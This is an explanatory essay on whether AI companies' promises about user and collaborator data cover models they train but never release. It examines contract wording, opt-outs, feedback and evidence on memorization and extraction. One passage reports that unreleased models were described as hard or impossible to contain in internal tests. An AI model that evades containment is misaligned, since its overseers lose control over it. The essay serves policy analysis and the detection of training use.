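# Training internal-only AI models on user and collaborator data: what company promises cover and how they could be checked

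## What data do AI companies receive, and what is an internal-only model?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text, code or proofs from a very large number of examples. AI companies get some of these examples from people who use their products and from outside experts who help test them, and they publish promises about how they will use this data. They also train internal-only models, which they do not release. Whether a promise about data still protects anyone when it is used to train such a model depends on the promise's wording and on what the company does with the model.

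Suppose a mathematician has worked for four years on a conjecture and gives draft chapters to an AI company's research program. The company promises not to train its "publicly available models" on anything participants submit. It then trains a research model on the drafts, runs it only on its own servers and never offers it to anyone. The model proves the conjecture using an approach partly developed in the drafts, and the company publishes the theorem. The company has kept its promise as worded, because the model was never publicly available, but the mathematician has lost the chance to publish the proof first.

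The case is invented, including the quoted phrase. Its promise is a release-only pledge, meaning a data-use promise whose wording covers only models offered to the public or to customers. The gap this leaves is only hypothetical so far. It would be real if a company has worded its promise this way, which can be checked by reading the promises, and if private work in the training data can shape what a model later produces.

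### Who supplies the data

According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company trains on publicly available internet content, information it obtains through partners, and what its users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. AI companies can receive unpublished work as user data or collaborator data. User data is whatever people type, upload or generate when using a company's AI products, including their feedback on answers. Collaborator data is work that benchmark authors, contractors, testers or research partners give the company.

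Consumers hold personal accounts, free or paid. OpenAI may train on what they enter into ChatGPT or its coding agent Codex unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked consumers to choose whether it may train on their data since its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Google may use saved chats to train generative models while a setting called Keep Activity is on, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

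Opting out does not always cover chats shared through feedback. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, the entire conversation becomes available for training. When a Google user sends feedback with Keep Activity off, the feedback includes their last 24 hours of chats.

Business customers, by contrast, are opted out of training by default. OpenAI does not train on inputs or outputs from its business products or its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model, unless the customer opts in. As an incentive, OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* offers free daily usage to eligible organizations that share their traffic and up to seven free evaluation runs a week to those that share their evaluations. Evaluation and fine-tuning data are probably more useful to an AI developer than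 ordinary chats, since they consist of tests and worked examples that customers have prepared for their own fields. Anthropic excludes commercial customers' chats and coding sessions from training unless they join its Development Partner Program, send feedback or otherwise opt in.

Whether someone counts as a consumer or a business customer depends on the contract, not the content they submit. The same proof falls under one default when typed into a personal account and the other when typed into a workspace that a university has bought as a business product. A large amount of unpublished research may pass through these accounts. OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it was giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models.

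Collaborators supply less material than users, but it is often expert work that a company cannot collect from the open internet. Scientific American reported that thirty mathematicians met in Berkeley, California, in the spring of 2025 and spent two days giving an OpenAI reasoning model problems they had devised. Other collaborators never deal with the AI company. Epoch AI, a research group, pays mathematicians to write unsolved problems for its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, each with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to any party, so a mathematician's work can reach a developer through two agreements, and the mathematician is party to only one of them. Collaborators also have no settings page to consult. OpenAI uses material from human trainers and researchers "where permitted under our policies and agreements",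 and what an agreement permits will vary by project.

### What happens to a conversation

The same drafts could also reach a company in a more ordinary way, if the mathematician pastes them into a chatbot on a personal account with training switched on.

When a user submits a prompt, the company receives the prompt, any attached files and the model's reply. Google also collects content from connected apps and a record of the steps the model took to respond. How long the company stores the conversation depends on the user's choices. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not, and it excludes deleted conversations from future training. Google deletes activity after 18 months by default, but it keeps chats that a human has reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. OpenAI lets authorized staff view user content for a short list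 of purposes, which includes improving model performance unless the user has opted out, and it logs each access.

Filtering removes material the company does not want a model to learn from. OpenAI (2025) described first excluding spam, illegal content and sites that aggregate personal data, then removing duplicates, then using a purpose-built tool to mask personal information such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. De-identification removes the link between a text and the person who wrote it. OpenAI separates conversations from user accounts before using them to improve models. According to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic likewise separates them from user IDs, and it filters or obscures sensitive data. Google disconnects chats from accounts before passing them to outside reviewers.

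These measures all protect privacy, but they do little to protect the mathematician's ideas. To de-identify data, the company removes names and account details, but the ideas may remain. Because a lemma is not personal information, a privacy filter can work perfectly and still leave every step of an unpublished argument in place. De-identification may even make the mathematician's position worse, because a text with no link to an account is harder to find if its author later asks where it went. Google's privacy settings do not control the processing of chats to create anonymized data for improving its services.

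During selection, companies choose which of the remaining texts go into each dataset. Google, for example, says that human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses. A reviewer's corrected answer is derived data, meaning material made from user or collaborator data, such as summaries, ratings, synthetic examples or test results. Derived data may remain after the original chat is deleted.

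A company can then use the selected data at several stages of a model's development. In pre-training, the first broad training on text, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment. The training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its behavior, to improve these predictions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve tasks. At this stage, OpenAI uses feedback from paid trainers, employees, outside testers and users whose settings allow it. Evaluation measures how the model performs on tasks without changing its weights, although the company may act on the scores.

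Testing a model on someone's unsolved research problem in mathematics can harm that person even if the company never trains on anything they wrote, because the company may get the solution. OpenAI evaluates its models on open research problems during development, and in May 2026 one such evaluation, of an unreleased model, produced a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture.

Developers save a model many times during training. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, and a company can use one while training continues. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites Anthropic's account of deploying several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional internal use during the late stages of its training. Customers receive only the version that the company releases. A release-only pledge is therefore awkward to apply, even for a company that intends to honor it, because staff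 choose the training data months before anyone knows which checkpoints, if any, will be released.

### What counts as an internal-only model

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organization that developed it, a definition that much of the later literature has adopted. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internally deployed models by their tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, and so includes models that customers can also buy. This definition suits the study of safety risks. The earlier one is more useful for data promises, because a promise that covers only released models does not apply to models that outsiders cannot access. An internal-only model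 is therefore one that a company trains and uses itself but does not offer to anyone outside.

Many models are internal-only for a while because they are unfinished or still being tested. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release in 2023. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in internal use for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Even a few weeks of internal use can now matter. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, 2026, disclosed that the company had begun training a new internal model on August 28 and that, in the 24 days since, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems.

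Companies also hold back some models that are strong enough to sell. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they offer the public. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to stop releasing frontier models and reserve them for internal use, and some thought that training itself should stop. The sources are anonymous, and the size of the gap in ability is unclear from outside. There is little doubt that a gap exists, because OpenAI has published the work of its unreleased model under its own name, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician at Anthropic presented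 was made with a research version of Claude that the public cannot use. Anthropic's reply to Axios assumed that companies use unreleased models internally. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company's responsibility covers how it uses models itself.

The reasons for withholding models in Mills's account all concern safety, and nobody in it proposes keeping a model internal to get around promises to users. But a pledge that covers only released models would still not cover the withheld ones, and the most capable models would be the first affected. Stix and colleagues had predicted in April 2025 that a growing number of AI systems would only ever be used inside the companies that built them.

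Companies also build some models as internal tools and never intend to sell them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request and which companies use for research. Anthropic discloses that when its systems flag a consumer's conversation for safety review, it may use the conversation to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the company's usage rules. This is a real example of user data going into models built for internal work, though for a limited purpose. Companies use other internal models, called teachers, to produce examples or answers for training another model, a process known as distillation.

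Internal-only models may have no release date, which would otherwise be a natural time to check what went into them. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can fine-tune an internal system continuously on proprietary data, while a product tends to change in distinct versions that customers notice. Outsiders have no similar way to notice changes to an internal system, and may not know that it exists.

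### What a company can do with a model it does not release

A company can keep a model internal and still publish what it produces, such as research. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a broad set of new mathematical results from what it called an "internal frontier model" (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. A week earlier, AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study, had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models (*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, 2026). It warned of a "two-tier system" in which the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field.

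Mathematicians value theorems, and credit goes to whoever proves one first. A promise about which models go on sale therefore protects mathematicians against a lesser danger than being beaten to a proof. These episodes show that an unreleased model can compete with the people who might have supplied its data, though none of them shows by itself that private drafts were used to train the models concerned.

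Code is a less visible output. Kwon and Casper cite a pre-2026 estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote roughly 90% of the company's internal code. Charnock and colleagues record that OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases, and that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If user data improved an internal coding model, the benefit would spread through everything the company built with it, and no customer could identify where their own work had ended up.

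A company can also use an internal model to make training data. OpenAI increasingly generates synthetic data with its own models to train future ones. In the invented case, the company could have its research model write thousands of worked proofs and then train its next public chatbot on them. The chatbot might learn a technique from the mathematician's drafts without ever processing the drafts themselves. Whether the company had broken its promise would depend on whether "training on" the drafts includes training on data derived from them. If a release-only pledge doesn't specify this, the mathematician has no clear answer.

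## What exactly do the promises cover, and where do they stop?

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published promises refer to "models" or "our models", which includes models that a company builds and keeps for itself. The gap in the mathematician's case is therefore possible, but these two companies' promises do not have it. A mathematician is more likely to run into other limits. Consumers have no promise about training until they opt out, an opt-out does not cover everything, and outsiders can seldom read the agreements that research partners sign.

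Most of the wording of these promises is in four contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to personal accounts. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's Services Agreement apply to businesses. The table uses the May 2025 text of the Services Agreement. OpenAI replaced that text on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company terms. OpenAI (2026) still tells business customers that it does not train its models on their data by default. For data sent through the API, that promise starts on March 1, 2023, according to text quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy* (2026).

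| Whose data | Which data | Which act | Which models | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: consumers who opt out | New conversations, but not feedback | Training | "Our models" | From the opt-out onward |
| OpenAI: businesses | Inputs and outputs, but not feedback | Any use outside four listed purposes, including to "develop or improve the Services" | The list of purposes applies to every model; the ban on improvement mentions only "the Services" | API data since March 1, 2023 |
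| Anthropic: consumers who opt out | Chats and coding sessions, but not feedback or chats flagged for safety | Training | "Our models" | Future training, but not training already under way |
| Anthropic: businesses | Inputs and outputs, but not feedback | Training; a confidentiality clause limits other uses | "Models" | From acceptance of the terms |

None of the four promises mentions derived data, and none mentions evaluation by name.

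### Wording that could depend on release

Anthropic's promise to businesses is the simplest. The company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", which includes whatever the customer or its users submit and whatever the model returns. "Services" refers to where the data came from, so it doesn't limit which models the ban covers.

Elsewhere in the same contract, Anthropic agrees to defend customers against intellectual property claims over the data it used to train "a model that is part of the Services", which would exclude a model it keeps for itself. The training ban has no such qualifier, and a customer could argue that the difference was deliberate. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but under Anthropic's terms neither side counts as the drafter, so the customer would have to win that argument on the wording alone.

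OpenAI's wording for businesses comes closer to a promise that covers only released products. OpenAI promises not to use customer content to "develop or improve the Services". It defines those as services for businesses and developers "made available for purchase or use", together with associated software and tools. A research model that never leaves the company is not available for purchase or use. If the clause ended there, OpenAI could argue that it was free to train such a model on a customer's proofs.

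The clause also lists permitted purposes. OpenAI may use customer content only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. An older version, OpenAI's *Business Terms*, had the same list without abuse prevention. Training an internal model to prove theorems fits none of these purposes. A customer negotiating a contract should therefore care more about keeping the list than about the ban on improvement, although the ban looks more like a promise about AI training.

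A list of permitted purposes also protects derived data better. A company that promises only not to "train on" a proof might still summarize the proof and train on the summary. But if the company may use the proof only to provide a service, it breaks its promise as soon as it writes the summary for its own research. Anthropic's confidentiality clause similarly limits its use of business customers' content to exercising its rights and performing its obligations under the contract. Testing a research model on a customer's unsolved problem is hard to justify as either of these.

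In the consumer terms, the word "Services" limits what OpenAI may do with users' content, but it gives users only a weak argument against the training of internal-only models. The terms let OpenAI use content to "provide, maintain, develop, and improve our Services", and a user could argue that a model kept inside the company is not one of those services. However, OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also lists conducting research among the company's uses of personal data, and it gives training "the models that power ChatGPT" only as an example of how OpenAI uses content. Anthropic's permission is already broader, since it covers developing "other products and services" as well as training models.

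The version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* that applied before September 2025 explicitly allowed the company to train safety classifiers and "internal generative models" on conversations flagged for possible violations. At the time, Anthropic otherwise promised consumers not to train on their chats. A company that wanted to treat internal models differently could easily say so in its policy.

### What an opt-out leaves behind

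For a consumer, the training setting matters far more than any of this. A mathematician who leaves it on has given permission to train on their data, and neither company limits that permission to models it will release.

When a user turns the setting off, OpenAI promises not to train its models on new conversations, but it makes no matching promise about earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic will exclude both new and previously stored chats from future training. The data remains in any training that has already started and in models already trained.

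The exception for training already under way is hard to apply to an internal model that a company fine-tunes continuously. The company could keep using old chats for a long time if it counts all the fine-tuning as one process, but would have to stop using them at the next round if each round counts as new training. Anthropic's explanation does not make clear which interpretation applies.

OpenAI removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already de-identified them and separated them from the account, which it does when a user allows training. The user must therefore delete a chat before this happens to withdraw its text. OpenAI also reserves the right to use de-identified data for research. It promises not to try to re-identify the data, which protects the mathematician's name but not the lemma. A temporary chat is safer for unpublished work because OpenAI does not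 use it to improve models while it remains temporary. If the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings.

An opt-out does not cover feedback, and users grant companies broad rights over it. OpenAI may use feedback "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use it "however we choose". When a consumer rates an answer, Anthropic treats the related conversation as part of the feedback, and it keeps feedback for five years, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. If the mathematician has opted out but pastes in a draft and clicks thumbs-down because Claude misread a lemma, Anthropic may train any model on the conversation, including the draft.

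Both companies also claim rights over feedback from businesses. OpenAI defines it as feedback "regarding the Services", which suggests it covers comments about the product more than the customer's own documents. Neither business contract makes clear whether rating an answer turns the whole conversation into feedback. An organization with unpublished research could avoid the question by telling its staff not to rate answers.

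Anthropic may also train on conversations flagged for safety review even if the user has opted out, both to enforce its rules and to "advance our safety research." Most mathematics would never be flagged, but research on breaking encryption might be.

The promises are least clear about evaluation. The opt-outs refer to training, while OpenAI says it may use different types of information for pre-training, post-training and evaluation. If a user who has opted out submits an unsolved problem, the wording does not clearly prevent the company from adding it to a private test. OpenAI does stop its staff from viewing such a user's content to improve model performance, so in practice it may apply the opt-out more widely than the wording requires. There is no public evidence that either company tests models on opted-out users' conversations.

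Business users have a different problem because somebody else may make the choice for them. OpenAI lets organizations share data for individual projects or the whole organization, and uses it to measure model quality and to inform future evaluation and training. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can join the Development Partner Program by switching on a setting, after which Anthropic may use the customer's data "to train models". In both cases the customer is the university or company, so an administrator's decision could put the drafts of a researcher working in its account into a training set.

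### How long a promise lasts

The promises can change, and consumers have the least protection when they do. Anthropic's earlier consumer terms ruled out training on non-public data, except feedback and flagged material. Anthropic ended that promise in August 2025 (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's current consumer terms, anyone who does not accept a change has to stop using the product. OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users.

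Businesses have firmer terms. Anthropic must give them 30 days' notice of most changes, and the changes do not apply retroactively, so a proof submitted under a ban on training should stay covered by that ban. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, most updates did not apply to order forms both sides had already signed. If a customer left, OpenAI had to delete the customer's content within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and abusive material. The agreement did not mention summaries or scores that OpenAI might already have made from the content.

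A user who proved a breach might not recover much. OpenAI caps what it owes a consumer at $100 or the fees from a recent twelve-month period, whichever is greater. Anthropic's cap is the same, except that it counts six months of fees. A mathematician who lost credit for a theorem would also find it hard to put a dollar value on the loss.

### What the Stanford study found

Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes the broadest comparison of consumer policies so far, from October 2025. Jennifer King and colleagues collected 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including privacy policies, linked subpolicies and the guidance users can reach from a chat window. Using a method based on California's consumer privacy law, they asked whether each company trains on chats, what personal data it collects for training and from where,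 and how users can opt in or out.

All six companies trained on users' chats by default. Some, but not all, offered an opt-out. Some kept the data indefinitely, some let human reviewers read transcripts for training, and only some said they removed identifying details first. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also routinely combined chats with information from their other products, such as searches and purchases. King's team concluded that the policies left out essential information about what developers do, and recommended a federal privacy law, training only on the chats of people who opt in, and filtering out personal information by default.

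King's team studied privacy and did not ask which models the companies train, so their findings cannot rule out a pledge at Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon that covers only released models. The findings do show that such a pledge would have been irrelevant to many consumers, because they had no promise against training at all. The study did not include xAI.

A year later, in September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reported that most major chatbots still trained on consumer conversations unless users opted out. Anthropic used to claim permission to "train our models and improve our Services", but since July 2026 it has claimed permission to "train and improve Anthropic AI models", according to a comparison by ConductAtlas. The new wording makes it a little harder to argue that internal models fall outside either the permission or the opt-out. In the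 same update, Anthropic added a description of the data it collects from people who take part in its studies and interviews, which it may combine with their account data for aggregated analysis.

Business customers have become more suspicious, even though the promises made to them are stronger. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, published in September 2026 and based on reporting by The Information, described companies that limited which models their staff could use because they feared for their intellectual property. The concern began in June, when Anthropic started retaining customer data from its Fable model to check for misuse. Under Anthropic's terms, retention for models it designates "Covered Models" overrides any earlier agreement to keep no data. This does not permit training on the data, but customers whose data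 Anthropic previously never stored now have to rely on the training ban.

### Agreements with collaborators

Much less is public about the terms covering collaborator data. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their standard customer terms, but people who write test problems, grade answers or try unreleased models usually sign separate agreements. The few published details suggest that collaborators often give up protections that customers have.

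Pre-release testers are the clearest example. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists joining its Trusted Tester Program as one way of explicitly opting in to training. A mathematician who joined to try a new model on a draft would be giving Anthropic permission to train on the draft.

Contractors are in a different position, because a company that pays for worked solutions usually wants to train on them. Contractors are more likely to worry about unpaid background work, such as a private method they used to produce the answers. Confidentiality terms may not protect that work, since they mostly stop contractors from disclosing other people's information. OpenAI, for example, sends portions of user content to outside firms for annotation and requires those firms to keep it confidential.

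Benchmark authors who sell their problems to an intermediary depend on whatever restrictions it has passed on to the AI company. In the dispute over *FrontierMath*, mathematicians learned how much those restrictions can matter. Research partners and data suppliers, by contrast, deal directly with the companies. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists data from third-party partnerships among the company's training sources, but does not list what each partner agreed to.

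The published terms may not be the ones that apply to a particular customer. In OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the order form took priority over the standard text, so a customer could negotiate a stronger or weaker data clause that nobody else would see. Neither side could make a public statement about the relationship or the agreement without written permission. OpenAI would show a customer its security audit reports on request, but the reports counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Under these terms, a university might have excellent protections but be unable to tell another university how it got them.

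Researchers who rely on a non-disclosure agreement should check whether it restricts use as well as disclosure. Both companies' standard business terms do. An agreement that restricts only disclosure would work much like a release-only pledge, because a company can train an internal model on a secret proof without disclosing the proof to anyone.

### The case for a release-only pledge

A company has sensible reasons to promise less about internal models than about released ones. People who worry about AI training often imagine a model revealing their private text to a stranger who asks it a question. Strangers can do this only with a model they can access, and the users of an internal model are employees, whom the company can bind to confidentiality and whose access it can log. A pledge about released models therefore covers the models through which most leaks to the public would occur.

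Most experimental models never become products, and some useful safety work would not happen if every experiment required permission from everyone whose data it used. For example, a safety team may have to train a classifier on real examples of misuse, and an engineer testing a privacy filter may need to train a small model on unfiltered text to see what it memorizes.

OpenAI gives its customers a similar freedom. Its business terms bar customers from using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, but let them use it to build models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they do not distribute or sell those models. OpenAI evidently accepts that keeping a model internal can make training on someone else's material less harmful.

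However, OpenAI accepts this only for models that sort data. A customer may not train a competing chatbot on OpenAI's output, even for internal use. Anthropic likewise forbids customers to use its services to build a competing product or train competing models. Both companies recognize that supplying a rival's training material can hurt the supplier, even if none of the material leaks. The mathematician has the same concern, because they planned to publish the drafts eventually and want secrecy mainly so that they can finish first.

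Another weakness in the leakage argument is that an internal model might write training data for a public one. Ideas from the original data could then still reach strangers, unless the pledge also covers derived data.

A pledge that covers only released models could be reasonable for ordinary conversations, where privacy is the main concern, if the company has strong internal controls. For unpublished research, such a pledge doesn't cover the harm the supplier has most reason to fear. A company could keep its freedom to experiment by asking for consent to particular safety uses, which is a smaller request than permission to train any internal model for any purpose.

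### A promise that would cover the mathematician

In the invented case, the company promised not to train its "publicly available models" on anything participants submit. A fuller version might read:

> Unless a participant agrees in writing, we will use their submissions, and anything we make from them, only to run the tasks the participant requests, meet legal duties and investigate abuse. We will not use this material to train, fine-tune, evaluate or choose between models, including models and checkpoints we never offer outside the company. "Anything we make from them" includes de-identified copies, summaries, ratings, synthetic examples and test results. This promise covers feedback and continues after the program ends.

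If the promise also covers internal models and checkpoints, the company can't use expert work to train a research model built to solve hard problems, where that work may be most valuable. The administrative burden is small, because excluding the drafts from every model is easier than excluding them only from the ones that turn out to be public.

A promise that also covers "anything we make from them" is much harder to keep. The company must record which summaries, ratings and synthetic examples came from the drafts, and keep those records as the material moves between teams. If someone trains a teacher model on the drafts by mistake, the company may have to discard everything the teacher has produced since. The company would probably ask for an exception for simple statistics, such as how many files participants uploaded, and the mathematician could safely agree to that.

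If the promise also rules out evaluation, the company gives up good tests, because a model is unlikely to have seen the answers to unpublished problems. A complete ban would defeat the purpose of a program that exists to test models on research problems, so there the written consent has to set the limits. It could name the models that the company will test and settle in advance who may publish a solution. The ban on choosing between models prevents a less direct use of the drafts. Without it, a company could run five checkpoints on the drafts and continue training the one that does best, which would let the drafts influence the final model even though none of the checkpoints trained on them. A company that has other tests loses little by following this ban.

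The company may use the data only for the listed purposes, so it would have to return to participants whenever it thought of a new use. Its safety team may investigate abuse but needs participants' separate agreement to train a classifier on what it finds. Because the promise also covers feedback, the company loses a cheap source of expert corrections, although it could still ask a participant to donate a particular exchange. The promise outlasts the program, so later management could not reverse it by updating a web page.

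No wording can reserve the conjecture for the mathematician. A company that kept to every term might still prove it first, using a model trained only on published papers. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude information that the company develops independently, and a research agreement would almost certainly do the same. The mathematician would then need a way to tell an independent proof from one that drew on the drafts.

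## How could private work shape a model that is never released?

In the invented case, the research model proved the conjecture with an approach partly developed in the mathematician's drafts. The company could have caused this in five ways: by training the model on the drafts, rewarding it for solving problems taken from them, using them as a test for choosing between checkpoints, training it on summaries or synthetic examples made from them, or letting it look them up while it worked. All five work equally well on a model that is never released, but they leave different evidence, and some leave almost none.

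### Training on the drafts

Training on a draft changes a model's weights so that the model assigns slightly higher probability to the draft's wording, and perhaps to similar arguments. Membership inference methods are designed to detect this kind of increase. The weights contain no separate copy of the draft.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) separates memorization, in which a model gives a training text an unusually high probability, from extraction, in which someone prompts the model to reproduce the text. A model can encode a text that no prompt will reliably make it reproduce. The company might still have trained on the mathematician's draft even if the model was given half a page of it and failed to continue it.

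According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported finding about memorization is that it increases with repetition. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into web text up to 256 times each, then training models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on that text. A single insertion raised accuracy on questions from three benchmarks. The larger model gave a measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in its training data than to passages that never appeared, but the study detected verbatim recall only at 16 or more repetitions.

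The same insertions left weaker traces when the surrounding training text was five times as large. When Wei's team inserted a text only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer showed signs of it. When they inserted it only during the last quarter, the model retained more than when they spread the insertions evenly. Companies probably use expert material mostly in post-training, near the end of the process. This pattern suggests such material would last, but Wei's team tested only pre-training.

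Models rarely reproduce text word for word after seeing it only a few times. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained models with 3 billion weights on text that included book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. They gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model would produce them exactly at least once in a thousand tries. With ordinary training, 3,279 passages were extractable, about 1% of those tested, although many of the tested passages had appeared dozens of times.

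Fine-tuning results vary more. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained several models for three passes over a million web texts, then checked whether each model could reproduce the next 50 tokens of a text exactly. A Pythia model could do this for 0.33% of the texts, and an OLMo-2 model for 8.9%.

Larger models generally need fewer repetitions to memorize a text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that the memorization rate rises roughly with the logarithm of model size, but that it differs greatly between model families and that more capable models do not always memorize more. According to *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), a model has a roughly fixed capacity for memorizing, so it retains less about each text as the dataset grows. Training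 methods also affect memorization, and *Memory Dial* (2026) describes one that deliberately strengthens it. A stronger setting reduced the model's prediction error on texts that occurred exactly once in training from 3.42 to 2.94.

Leading companies' models are much larger than any of these and train on far more text, so it is hard to say how much one of them would retain from training on a draft once. The draft could plausibly leave some statistical trace, but the model probably couldn't reproduce it word for word unless the company trained on it many times.

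### Learning the method without the words

Suppose a mathematician's drafts contain a new way of turning a conjecture into an easier problem. A model trained on them could learn the method and apply it to a different special case, in different notation, without repeating a sentence. The mathematician's main loss would come from the model learning the method, though recited paragraphs would make it easier to prove that the model was trained on the drafts.

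The *Hubble* experiments give some reason to doubt that a model learns a method from a few exposures. Models that had memorized test questions had learned particular answers but very little about how to find them, since they improved little or not at all on new questions of the same type. On one benchmark, WinoGrande, they did worse on memorized questions that the researchers had reformatted than on questions they had never seen.

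But these experiments used small models trained mostly on web text. A research model that can already do the surrounding mathematics might be missing only one idea, which it could learn from a single draft. None of the experiments tested this. They show that memorization and skill don't always go together, so finding no copied text is only weak evidence that a model didn't learn the method.

### Ratings, tasks and rewards

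A company can also use the mathematician's conversations in post-training without training the model to predict the text of the drafts. If the mathematician rates answers, the company can use those ratings to train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

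Alternatively, the company can turn a lemma from the drafts into a reinforcement learning task. The model attempts it repeatedly, a checker identifies the successful attempts, and training reinforces whatever the model did in those. Even if the model never processes the mathematician's own proof, it still benefits from the mathematician's work in finding a statement worth proving, which may have taken months.

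A model trained by reinforcement learning can learn to reproduce its training questions, even though the training rewards good answers and not the repetition of questions. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with only the formatting that precedes a user's message. It produced some of its training questions word for word. For some questions, the probability that the model would produce them rose from about one in 100 billion before this training to one in 100,000 after it. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test on a company's closed model, because the company controls the formatting.

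A model may also retain material learned this way. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) studied false answers that reinforcement learning had accidentally rewarded. The models memorized these answers and recalled them about as well at later checkpoints as at earlier ones, even as training continued on other questions. A rewarded proof step might persist in the same way, although the study concerned factual answers.

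Reward models retain some of their data too. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model separately on 25 random subsets of people's ratings, then compared its predictions for each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. The model memorized pairs most when the rater strongly preferred one answer. A reward model could therefore retain some information about the mathematician's emphatic thumbs-down, while the model that eventually writes proofs receives only the reward model's scores.

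### Private tests

Testing a model on the drafts has the smallest direct effect on it. In the earlier example of five checkpoints, the drafts influenced only which one the company kept.

Picking one of *k* checkpoints reveals at most log₂ *k* bits about the drafts, or about 2.3 bits for five checkpoints. A hundred such choices could pass on at most 232 bits, the size of 29 characters of plain text, so the company cannot transfer a proof this way. But it can steer development toward models that are good at the mathematician's kind of problem, and choose training methods on the same basis.

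This limit applies only to choosing a checkpoint. If the company trains on a solution that the model found during the test, the drafts have become a training task. If the company uses only the scores, examining the weights would reveal no trace of the test, because the test didn't change them. The evidence would be in evaluation logs and in records of why staff picked that checkpoint.

### Summaries and synthetic examples

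A company can have a model summarize each argument in a draft, write questions and answers about it, or produce a hundred variations on its key lemma, and then train another model on the results. It may prefer this to training on the raw drafts, which contain false starts, private remarks and half-finished sentences.

Rewriting can make the content easier for a model to use. Wei and colleagues trained some models on varied paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies. When the biographies were repeated many times, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details when given only a name. But models trained on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, still failed to answer the originals. So a company that wanted its model to learn a lemma would have some reason to restate it in many ways, though these results don't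 show that the model would learn to use it in new proofs.

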